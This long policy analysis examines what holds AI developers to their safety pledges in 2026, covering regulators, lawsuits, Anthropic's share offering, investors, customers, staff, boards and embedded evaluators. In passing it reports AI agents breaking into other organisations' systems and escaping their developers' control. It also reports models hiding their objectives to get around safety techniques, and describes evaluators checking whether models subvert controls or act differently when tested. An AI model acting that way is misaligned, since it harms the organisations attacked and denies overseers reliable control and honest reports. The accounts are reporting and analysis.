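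Ofcom, the UK's media and online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain itself, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. The regulator opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January, as its *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act* confirms. By 15 January X had said it was blocking such edits. Ofcom welcomed the change but kept investigating. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* notes that the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, then opened its own inquiry.

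On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services (European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026)). The Commission is examining, among other things, whether X assessed the risks of xAI's Grok before adding it to the platform, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*.

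Four authorities had acted within weeks, but none appears to have reached a final decision. Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*, published on 14 October, explains that the regulator had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had broken the law. If Ofcom thinks X has, it must send the company a provisional view and consider its reply before ruling. It had not reached that stage after nine months. On 3 December, Vergnolle still described the Commission's investigation as open.

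The Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for other failings, including the poor quality of its advertising database. When Infokava published *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*, the only other company fined under the Digital Services Act was the shopping site Temu.

The investigations produced some changes. Ofcom found that accounts without a verified age could still see some pornography on X, and X fixed this. But CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Reuters found Grok still making sexualised images of people even when users told it that the subjects had not consented.

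Vergnolle's research suggests that X was failing to comply with the Digital Services Act well before January. X had published three annual reports on the risks of its service, and none mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X largely decided for itself what the reports would examine, as developers do with the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires. Vergnolle also cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, which fits the AI Safety Index's finding that xAI had no meaningful safety team.

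The EU has since added a more direct rule, which from 2 December 2026 bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law as much as better enforcement of its existing one.

### Why did missing documents get less attention?

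xAI missed its Seoul deadline for a safety framework by six months in 2025, and no public authority is known to have opened an inquiry. Less than a year later, Ofcom took one week to go from its first contact with X to a formal investigation.

One explanation is that regulators respond to visible victims and breaches of existing law, and a broken pledge usually involves neither. The main Grok case involved both, so their effects are hard to separate there, but a few other cases help distinguish them.

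| Case | Identifiable victims? | Did existing law clearly apply? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok images on X (2026) | Yes | Yes | Ofcom investigated within a week |
| Images made in the standalone Grok service (2026) | Yes | No, in the UK | No Ofcom investigation, but xAI restricted the service |
| Meta's risk assessment for Instagram Instants (2026) | None named | Yes | Ofcom opened an investigation |
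| OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex (2026) | No | Disputed | No action announced under SB 53 |
| xAI's late safety framework (2025) | No | No | No known inquiry |

The standalone Grok service could produce the same kind of images as Grok on X, but Ofcom couldn't investigate it because the Online Safety Act does not cover images that a chatbot makes in a private conversation. Even so, after Ofcom contacted xAI, the company blocked users from making images of real people in revealing clothing, and it later restricted pornography for British users. Public outrage over the images and Ofcom's open case against X probably helped persuade it.

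A regulator doesn't always need victims to open an investigation. In October 2026 Ofcom began investigating whether Meta had adequately assessed the risks of a new Instagram feature before launching it. Critics made a similar complaint about xAI, but Meta had a legal duty to do the assessment and xAI didn't.

Existing law therefore seems to determine whether a regulator can open a case, while victims affect how urgently it does so and how much a company will concede without a case. But law alone isn't always enough, as the GPT-5.3-Codex case suggests. That dispute is about ambiguous wording, whereas anyone can understand what is wrong with a sexual image of a child. Ofcom and the Commission were also already supervising X, so they had staff and procedures ready.

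If this is right, the AI Act should make missing documents riskier for developers, because a safety framework is now part of how they show compliance with a law that a regulator enforces. The August requests are some evidence that it will, although the AI Office sent them only after several break-ins over the summer.

### Australia and the Medicare files

In October 2026 OpenAI admitted that one of its agents had opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had reported the incident late, and Australia opened an inquiry. Bot Mutiny lists the incident in its tracker of OpenAI's rogue agents. California alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked government databases abroad, and may be referring partly to this case.

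The incident would be grave if the files were patients' medical claims, but it might not be if they were technical instructions for doctors' software. No findings from the inquiry appear to be public.

The late notice may matter more than the files. An organisation can't change its passwords or warn the people affected until it knows that someone has broken in. Hugging Face noticed its own break-in, but a victim that doesn't notice relies entirely on the developer to tell it. A developer that delays can increase the damage, and it also makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether the safeguards it had promised were in place.

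### British Columbia's suit

British Columbia sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. The Canadian province wants compensation for a mass shooting in the town of Tumbler Ridge that February, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people, including five students. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* reports that the province accuses the company of negligence, "aiding and abetting a mass shooting" and selling a defective product.

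British Columbia argues mainly that OpenAI knew about a danger and did nothing, rather than that it broke a safety pledge. According to the complaint, as described in Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the company flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. Its reviewers concluded that the user posed a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities. OpenAI's leaders allegedly refused because the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" threat. The company closed the account, but the shooter opened another one.

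OpenAI has said it saw no evidence of an imminent attack, and that it would have reported the account under guidelines it has since adopted. Altman apologised to the town in April, according to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*.

The suit still draws on OpenAI's published policies. The province criticises the Model Spec, OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave, for telling ChatGPT to "assume best intentions". British Columbia is objecting to the guideline itself, whereas the usual complaint is that a developer neglected its commitments. The province also cites OpenAI's privacy policy to answer the company's argument that it was protecting the user's privacy. The policy allowed OpenAI to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public but didn't require it, so the policy weakens the company's argument but doesn't prove that OpenAI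 broke a promise.

The province says it sued in California because that is where OpenAI decided not to call the police. Damages would also probably be much larger there than in a Canadian court. OpenAI has already asked the court to dismiss suits by the victims' families, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, and it could make the same argument against the province.

British Columbia wants OpenAI to pay for the emergency response and a new school, hand over the chat logs and make ChatGPT safer. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has also asked the federal government to change Canada's Criminal Code so that prosecutors can hold AI companies responsible for crimes that arise from their technology.

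## Do investors, customers and staff penalise a poor safety record?

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November 2026 in the largest share offering on record. The FTC was investigating the company at the time, and less than four months earlier Anthropic had admitted that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Investors ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer, despite 93 pages of warnings. Customers don't seem to have punished Anthropic or OpenAI for safety failures either. Staff have had more influence, mainly because they know what happens inside a developer, but they have rarely stopped one from building or releasing a model.

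### What did Anthropic tell investors?

A company that sells shares to the American public must publish a prospectus with a section on risk factors, listing what could harm the business. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. The risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages (28%), according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI and listed its shares in June, they took up 38 of more than 250 pages (about 15%).

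Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to add adequate safeguards, which could make "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" more likely and hurt its business. It also warned that it would suffer if its safeguards failed to stop people from misusing its models, and that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to "sweeping regulatory responses".

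That last warning matters for deterrence because, if customers and lawmakers blame every developer for one company's accident, the careless company shares the damage with its rivals.

Anthropic also acknowledged that its models are becoming harder to check. The models write much of the company's code and do some of its safety research, and they have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. The company said its ability to measure whether models behave as intended "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that the prospectus also lists the company's safety stance as a risk, because it could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and lost government contracts.

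The press found all this extraordinary, but the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing down the danger. He noted that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats misbehaving models as an ordinary engineering problem. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The prospectus truthfully says that AI "could" pose such a risk, but omits his estimate. Since Amodei has given that estimate publicly, investors could hardly claim that he hid it.

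Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, argues that the 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus count harm to the public only where it might become a cost to the company (Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). He wants Anthropic to publish a second document on the risks to everyone else, which a prospectus isn't designed to cover. An accurate account of what pollution might cost DuPont's shareholders would not have made the people drinking the water any safer.

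### Can shareholders sue over a safety promise?

Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who bought a company's shares can sue it if the documents it filed to sell them misstate something material or omit a fact that investors need to understand the rest. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to mislead them. Their damages depend on how far the shares have fallen below the offering price, so anyone who sued while Anthropic was trading above its offering price of $83 would probably recover nothing. The company can also reduce what it owes by proving that the shares fell for other reasons.

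The Securities and Exchange Commission's general anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, applies to speeches and blog posts as well as formal filings. People who bought shares at a higher price can sue under it, but they have to prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the falsehood caused their loss.

These rules reward companies for writing long lists of risks. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, said in September that Anthropic's disclosures, once the commission had signed off on them, would limit the company's liability for securities fraud if there were a disaster (Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*). Investors who have read that a model might escape human control can't easily claim to be surprised if one does. The 93 pages are therefore partly legal protection, and weak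 evidence of how much Anthropic's investors or managers worry about safety.

The protection is incomplete, because a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already come true. In 2021 a US appeals court revived a suit against Alphabet on roughly these grounds. Alphabet had described privacy failures as a possibility in its filings after learning of a flaw in its Google+ social network.

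Anthropic told investors that its models could gain access to other people's systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. This had already happened at least four times. Because Anthropic had announced those incidents, shareholders would struggle to argue that it concealed them. The company would be in far more danger in court if it had known about an intrusion and kept it quiet.

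OpenAI will face the same problem when it lists its shares. It told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, but the state says the company withheld most of the details. OpenAI's lawyers will have to decide how much of this to disclose in the prospectus, and the threat of a shareholder suit might lead the company to reveal more than it did under California's subpoenas.

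On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei made a new promise that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", taking as long as necessary to be confident that they were safe and would remain under human control. He added in the same message, quoted by Hindustan Times, that it would not bend to business or political pressure.

Amodei's promise on 19 November sounds much firmer than Anthropic's prospectus. As thezvi reads the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow development only if the whole industry did. If he is right, Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down alone, a few weeks after the company had told investors it would not. A shareholder who lost money could try to use the difference against the company.

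But the case would be hard to win. Anthropic decides when it has enough confidence in a model, so a release that turned out badly would not by itself show that Amodei had lied. A shareholder would need something like an internal message in which senior staff said they lacked that confidence, a release that went ahead anyway, and a fall in the share price when the message came out. Investors who bought at $83 had also committed their money before he spoke.

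A company can often defend a forward-looking statement by showing that it came with meaningful warnings. Congress excluded statements made in connection with an initial public offering from that defence, and lawyers could argue over whether a listing-day message falls under that exclusion. No shareholder appears to have sued Anthropic over a safety statement.

The warnings that protect Anthropic from shareholder lawsuits could hurt it in product liability cases, which Coffee said were a different matter from securities fraud. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic told investors its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". A person harmed by one of its models could cite the prospectus to show that the company knew of the danger.

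### What does the share offering show?

In September it seemed that safety might cost Anthropic a lot of money. After Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development, there was speculation that the banks running its public offering would accept a lower valuation or postpone it. Altman said that "given everything happening with safety" it was "an ill-advised moment to go public".

Two months later, Anthropic easily found buyers for its shares. On 13 November it was seeking up to $64.4 billion and already had orders for about six times the shares available (Ghaffary and Forgash (2026), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma*). On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. Two days later, Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and sold more than it had planned. It also raised $26 billion from technology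 companies in a private sale (The Korea Times, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*). The shares closed about 17% above the offering price on their first day, even though the main US share indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan (2026), *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

A federal investigation and several publicly known break-ins did not stop a leading developer from raising a record sum, but they may have lowered the price investors were willing to pay. Without the break-ins, investors might have paid $90 a share.

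A fair test would compare Anthropic with a similar company that had a clean record, but OpenAI, Google and Meta have all disclosed intrusions of their own. SpaceX offers a very rough comparison, since most of its investors were presumably more interested in rockets and satellites than in AI. Its AI business, xAI, got an F from the Future of Life Institute, while Anthropic got a C+, and both companies completed very large offerings within six months. Former OpenAI staff had warned that xAI's safety record could complicate SpaceX's listing, but it went ahead.

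OpenAI's delayed listing is also a weak comparison. In September Altman gave safety as the reason for not listing in 2026, but OpenAI had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready before 2027. By November, Stan reports, he was telling Semafor that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. OpenAI seems to have chosen its own timing, and there is no sign that investors turned it away.

Anthropic's offering price gives one hint of a discount. It valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, whereas *Growth-slowdown dynamics* reports that investors were discussing a valuation of $2 trillion in September. Safety could explain some of the difference, but so could the wider fall in technology shares that autumn, and companies often set a low offering price to make sure that the shares sell.

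Share prices also move too much from day to day to reveal a penalty just large enough to deter neglect. In the invented example used earlier, a developer with a 0.3 chance of being caught needed to fear a loss of $4 billion before it would run its promised tests. That loss would take about 22 cents off an $83 share. Anthropic's shares fell 6.5% on 24 November alone, a loss of roughly $100 billion.

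Safety concerns don't appear to have caused the larger movements. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) found no single proven explanation for the fall below the offering price that week. It lists likely causes including a sell-off in technology shares, doubts about borrowing to spend on AI, and the prospect of more Anthropic shares coming onto the market. The shares recovered to just over $121 on 3 December. finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy at $121?* (2026) credits much of the rally to Nvidia, which had reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, after briefly removing him.

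Now that Anthropic has a daily share price, researchers could measure how it moves after the next safety incident. They will learn most if the news is sudden and concerns Anthropic alone. They could learn little from the break-ins of 2026, because investors knew about them months before the shares began trading.

### Why might investors not care?

Many of Anthropic's new shareholders will be index funds, which buy whatever is in the index they follow, regardless of a company's safety record. Intropic, an analytics firm, estimates that these funds will buy up to 30% of the shares offered by the end of 2026.

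The buyers in the private sale of Anthropic shares included Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC, which make or supply chips, and Google and Microsoft, which rent out computing power. If Anthropic slowed down for safety reasons, several of them could lose sales as well as money on their shares. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* includes a parody prospectus in which companies hacked by AI "are more likely to sell themselves to Nvidia" than to sue, which is close to what Hugging Face had done.

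The worst risks also give investors the least financial reason to act. An AI catastrophe that ended humanity would make every investment worthless, not just Anthropic's shares. As thezvi points out, the company's shares and bonds would then perform identically. A profit-seeking investor therefore has little reason to pay less for Anthropic because of a small chance of extinction. Investors have more financial reason to consider smaller disasters, in which shareholders could lose everything while the rest of the market survived.

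Investors may not insist that a developer move as fast as possible. Several told Hirsch and colleagues that Anthropic could keep growing even if it slowed some of its research, since most of its revenue comes from selling Claude to businesses. If they are right, Anthropic has more room to run careful tests than its executives sometimes suggest.

Anthropic's contracts leave it less room to delay a new model. It has committed to spending nearly $901 billion, mostly on computing power and chips. About $71 billion of that is due in the year to September 2027, or almost $6 billion a month, whether or not it has a new model to sell. At the end of October, its revenue was running at $81 billion a year, or $6.75 billion a month. It could afford a long delay only if customers kept paying for its old models.

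### Can shareholders vote for more safety?

Shareholders in a listed company can propose changes, such as an outside audit of its safety framework, and put them to a vote. In the United States, these votes are usually advisory. The rules there have long required shareholders to hold stock for at least a year before submitting a proposal, so new investors might have to wait.

Anthropic's outside shareholders could not pass a safety proposal that the founders opposed, even if they all voted for it. A company controlled by the seven founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*). The ordinary shares, some of which the founders also own, carry the other 49.9%.

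Issuing more shares won't dilute the founders' control, because the weight of their special share adjusts to stay at 50.1%. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, their control starts to lapse if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, after which a further 450-day period begins. Other events, including the dissolution of the founders' company, can end it. A separate trust elects most of the board.

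Whether the founders' ability to ignore shareholders protects safety depends on the founders themselves. They can resist pressure to skip tests and rush a model out, which would help Amodei keep his promise to resist business pressure, but they can also ignore shareholders who think they are being reckless.

A fall in the share price could influence Anthropic's founders more than any shareholder vote. Together they own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price. If a scandal cut the share price by 10%, they would lose about $15 billion, or a little over $2 billion each. DuPont's executives had retired or died by the time their company paid for its pollution, but Anthropic's founders are still in charge and would feel a loss immediately.

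### Insurers

Unlike shareholders, an insurer could in principle ask to see a developer's test results and charge more if the tests were poor. A developer that skipped a test would then pay higher premiums every year, even if no accident happened and no journalist found out.

This arrangement may not be available for the largest AI risks. Anthropic warned investors that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers have also been looking for ways to avoid smaller AI claims. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI to take effect in January 2026.

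A blanket insurance exclusion is a poor way to punish neglect because it denies cover to careful and careless developers alike, so a developer can't lower its premium by testing more thoroughly.

Exclusions leave more of the risk with the developer, which gives it some reason to be careful. But a company can't lose more than it has. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. If an accident did $1 trillion of damage, the victims or the public would bear most of the cost.

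### Do customers leave?

Customers could hurt a developer faster than a court could, because most can switch to a rival. Two market changes in 2026 suggest what makes them switch.

In February, Anthropic openly dropped its pledge to pause training. In April, it overtook OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Anthropic may have lost some customers by withdrawing the pledge, but evidently not enough to stop it from overtaking its main competitor.

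Anthropic began to struggle relative to OpenAI in the third quarter, according to thezvi, although OpenAI had the worse safety incident. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that quarter, while Anthropic disclosed smaller break-ins of its own. He attributes the shift to model quality, saying that people disliked several of Anthropic's releases while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Both companies might have grown faster without the incidents, but the effect of safety was too small to outweigh a better product.

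Price also seems to matter more than safety. Matt Rogers, chief executive of the technology company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". He said some open-source models were as good without the price tag. Several companies that release open models did badly in the AI Safety Index, including DeepSeek and Mistral, which both got an F. Businesses that switch to save money may therefore end up using a developer with a worse safety record.

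The 2026 campaign to leave ChatGPT is weak evidence about whether consumers care about safety, because the campaigners objected largely to OpenAI's ties to the Trump administration and its military work. A person who cancelled a subscription over a Pentagon contract might not have cancelled over a skipped test for biological risks. Some businesses may also have had political reasons for choosing Anthropic that spring, which makes its gains in April even harder to interpret.

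Fortune (2026) reports that in June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models after the two clashed over military uses of Claude. This is the clearest case of a developer losing a customer's business for reasons other than price or quality, but the reasons were political, and Anthropic had refused to loosen its restrictions.

Business customers may still act on safety, and would have good reason to leave if an agent misbehaved on their own networks. But most of the break-ins of 2026 hit other organisations, so customers could read about them and keep using the product.

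A few large customers could still influence Anthropic considerably. Its five largest customers account for about a quarter of its revenue, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose*. At October's revenue rate, that is roughly $20 billion a year, or $4 billion each on average. Before renewing a contract, one of them could ask for proof that Anthropic had followed its safety framework, and the company would have a strong reason to provide it.

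But some of the most important customers have other interests. Anthropic names Microsoft and SpaceX among the few customers on which it depends. Microsoft also invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it would lose as both an investor and a supplier if it drove Anthropic into a slowdown. SpaceX owns a competing developer, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether its safety complaints were sincere.

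### What can staff do?

Staff have resigned over safety at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that his team had struggled to get computing power. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit and warned that AI could kill all humans. According to NDTV, he left before his equity vested, and his willingness to give up that money makes it more likely that he believed his warning.

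Neither resignation appears to have changed what the company was building. OpenAI dissolved Leike's team, and Anthropic completed its share offering two months after Coxon left. Resignation also removes the people who care most about safety and leaves decisions to those more comfortable with the risks.

A developer might still fear losing many of its staff. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and $35 billion in revenue over the previous year, or $6.6 million per employee. Replacing a few hundred of its best researchers would be slow, and rivals would gladly hire those who left. But it isn't clear that a poor safety record makes it harder to recruit. Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, joined Anthropic in 2026, but a well-known researcher can have many reasons for choosing an employer. A useful study would compare how many job offers candidates turned down before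 and after an incident, but developers don't publish those figures.

Staff can also act together without leaving, as they did in July 2026 with a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Amodei published an essay with almost the same title, calling for a slower pace. He also offered outside evaluators the access to Anthropic's models that its employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

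If the letter helped bring this about, it achieved more than any shareholder has. But Amodei gave two other reasons for writing the essay: AI's growing ability to build its successors, and the hacks by rogue agents. He had also warned about AI risks for years. The letter may have made it easier for him to say publicly what he already believed.

Anthropic's listing could give its staff more power to hold the company to its safety commitments, or make them more cautious about doing so. It has created thousands of millionaires on paper. Employees who can sell their shares can afford to resign, but those with unvested shares have more to lose by leaving. Now that the shares have a market price, anyone who still owns them also stands to lose money by exposing a problem.

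### Who has the most leverage?

Staff have so far been more effective than customers or investors at penalising a poor safety record. OpenAI dropped its threat to former employees' equity within a week, probably in part because its current staff also stood to lose. Insiders also revealed that OpenAI's Superalignment team never got the computing power it was promised. Customers and investors can't penalise a developer for skipping a test if they never hear about it, so their influence depends partly on employees who are willing to talk.

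Staff have the most leverage over information and how the company treats its own people, and much less over expensive decisions. No resignation or letter is known to have made a developer cancel a model, whereas the Hugging Face incident and the tests that followed it contributed to two pauses in OpenAI's training and a shelved release.

Large business customers could gain more influence over developers than staff have if they wrote safety conditions into their contracts. They would have to demand evidence before an accident, such as test results and a third-party evaluator's report, and be prepared to buy a less capable model if the developer refused. In 2026 there is little sign that many of them would do this.

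Investors have less influence than you might expect from the amount they invest. They can refuse to buy a developer's shares, but Anthropic had far more willing buyers than it needed. Those who do buy shares can't outvote its founders.

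## What holds a developer to a pledge that no law requires?

A voluntary pledge binds a developer only if others can detect a breach and impose consequences for it, and the developer can't cancel the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. Few arrangements in AI meet all three conditions. The closest is probably OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, which OpenAI can't end on its own. But that agreement mostly covers who controls the company, with very little on how OpenAI tests its models.

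### Boards and trusts

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which still appoints the directors of the business. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own limits. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is not on the company's board but may attend all board meetings. The committee can therefore learn of a broken pledge long before the public does, though it depends heavily on what OpenAI's staff tell it. No decision by the committee to stop a release appears to be public.

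The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit did try once, and the outcome, if anything, supports his conclusion. In November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it couldn't run the company without the people who built the models.

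Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it set up in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they hold a special class of shares that now lets them elect a majority of the board. They can't block a release themselves. If they thought Anthropic was breaking a pledge, they would have to persuade the directors to act or replace them, and the release could happen before they managed either.

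Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that provision survived the November 2026 share offering, the founders, who control just over half the votes on general shareholder matters, would have most of the votes needed. There is also little evidence that the trust holds the company to its pledges. Anthropic's safety policy used to require the board to consult the trust before changing the policy, and the company still dropped its promise to pause training.

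### What did OpenAI promise Delaware and California?

OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and holds charitable assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states could have sued to block OpenAI's proposed restructuring. They used that threat to obtain promises. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

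OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After more than a year of review, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, accepted a version that kept it. Her conditions included the safety committee's power to halt releases and a rule that directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the original plan, called this rule "a critical foundational requirement".

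The rule is hard to enforce because whether a director has broken it depends on the director's reasons. A director who wants to release a model early to beat a competitor can sincerely describe this as serving the mission. OpenAI's Charter, the statement of principles that the company promised Delaware it would use, even says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AI affects society.

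The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI contains similar promises and stronger provisions for overseeing and enforcing them. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. OpenAI must give 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a move out of California, and must pay for the experts the state hires to review such a change. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

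OpenAI's agreement with California still leaves the company a way out, because the nonprofit keeps control of the business only while it holds a particular class of shares, and the nonprofit's board may decide to give them up. California would have 21 days to study that decision and could sue, but the agreement doesn't give it a veto. The agreement also sets no penalty, so a judge would have to decide the penalty for a breach.

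The memorandum is vague about how OpenAI should conduct safety work. OpenAI promises to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others" as it develops AI, and almost any measure could satisfy that. By contrast, anyone can check whether the safety committee's chair and at least one other director of the nonprofit stay off the company's board, as promised, but this doesn't show whether the company ran its safety tests.

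This may be why California's two claims against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident rely on other laws. The memorandum could still help California, because Bonta agreed not to oppose the restructuring on condition that OpenAI had told him everything material. If the suit revealed serious safety problems that the company knew about in 2025 and kept from him, he could argue that OpenAI had not met this condition. A judge would probably be reluctant to undo the restructuring of a company that had since raised so much money, but OpenAI would not want to take that risk.

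Delaware is also investigating OpenAI. Baker (2026) reported on 2 November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that the state had served the company with a subpoena.

OpenAI can't cancel the undertakings alone, but both agreements depend on elected officials to enforce them, and the AI industry can try to influence who those officials are. Baker (2026) reported in *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* that a political group linked to the industry paid for a burst of advertising in the 2026 Democratic primary for Delaware attorney general.

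### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024 to enforce its founding purpose. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman of turning a charity into a business that made them rich. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

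Elon Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland. The jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. He had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and the jury accepted OpenAI's argument that he had known about its commercial plans for longer than that. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once. The claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI abandon its mission failed for the same reason.

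Musk said he would appeal. The judge thought he might struggle, because when the time limit ran out was a question of fact and she saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer (Seetharaman, Stempel and Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI defeats Elon Musk's lawsuit, removes obstacle to IPO*). An antitrust claim against OpenAI and Microsoft was still undecided in May (SFist, 2026, *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case*).

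The court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose, but the verdict shows how awkward it is to sue over a promise that a company abandons gradually. Musk told the court that suspecting someone might steal your car isn't the same as having it stolen. That distinction is fair, but a donor who waits for proof may run out of time to sue, and one who sues at the first warning will be told that nothing has happened yet.

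Musk was also a poor representative of the public, since he owned a rival developer with a worse safety record. Few other people could have sued in his place, because the law generally leaves the enforcement of a charity's purpose to attorneys general, and most people who might suffer from unsafe AI never gave OpenAI any money. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* adds that the judge seemed deeply hesitant to undo the work of public officials. If other judges share that hesitation, OpenAI's agreements with Delaware and California will bind it but also partly protect it from private suits.

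### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic promised to let third-party evaluators work inside the company with the same access as its employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The argument for embedding evaluators is that most outside testing happens too late. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that checks on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

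OpenAI announced its first agreements in mid-November, with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks judging the quality of the company's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

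The terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), Apollo may speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, and must send follow-up questions about confidential information through OpenAI.

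The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but pointed out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This is the largest gap for enforcing pledges, because an evaluator could spend months inside OpenAI doing excellent work on deceptive models and never learn that the company had skipped a test it promised to run.

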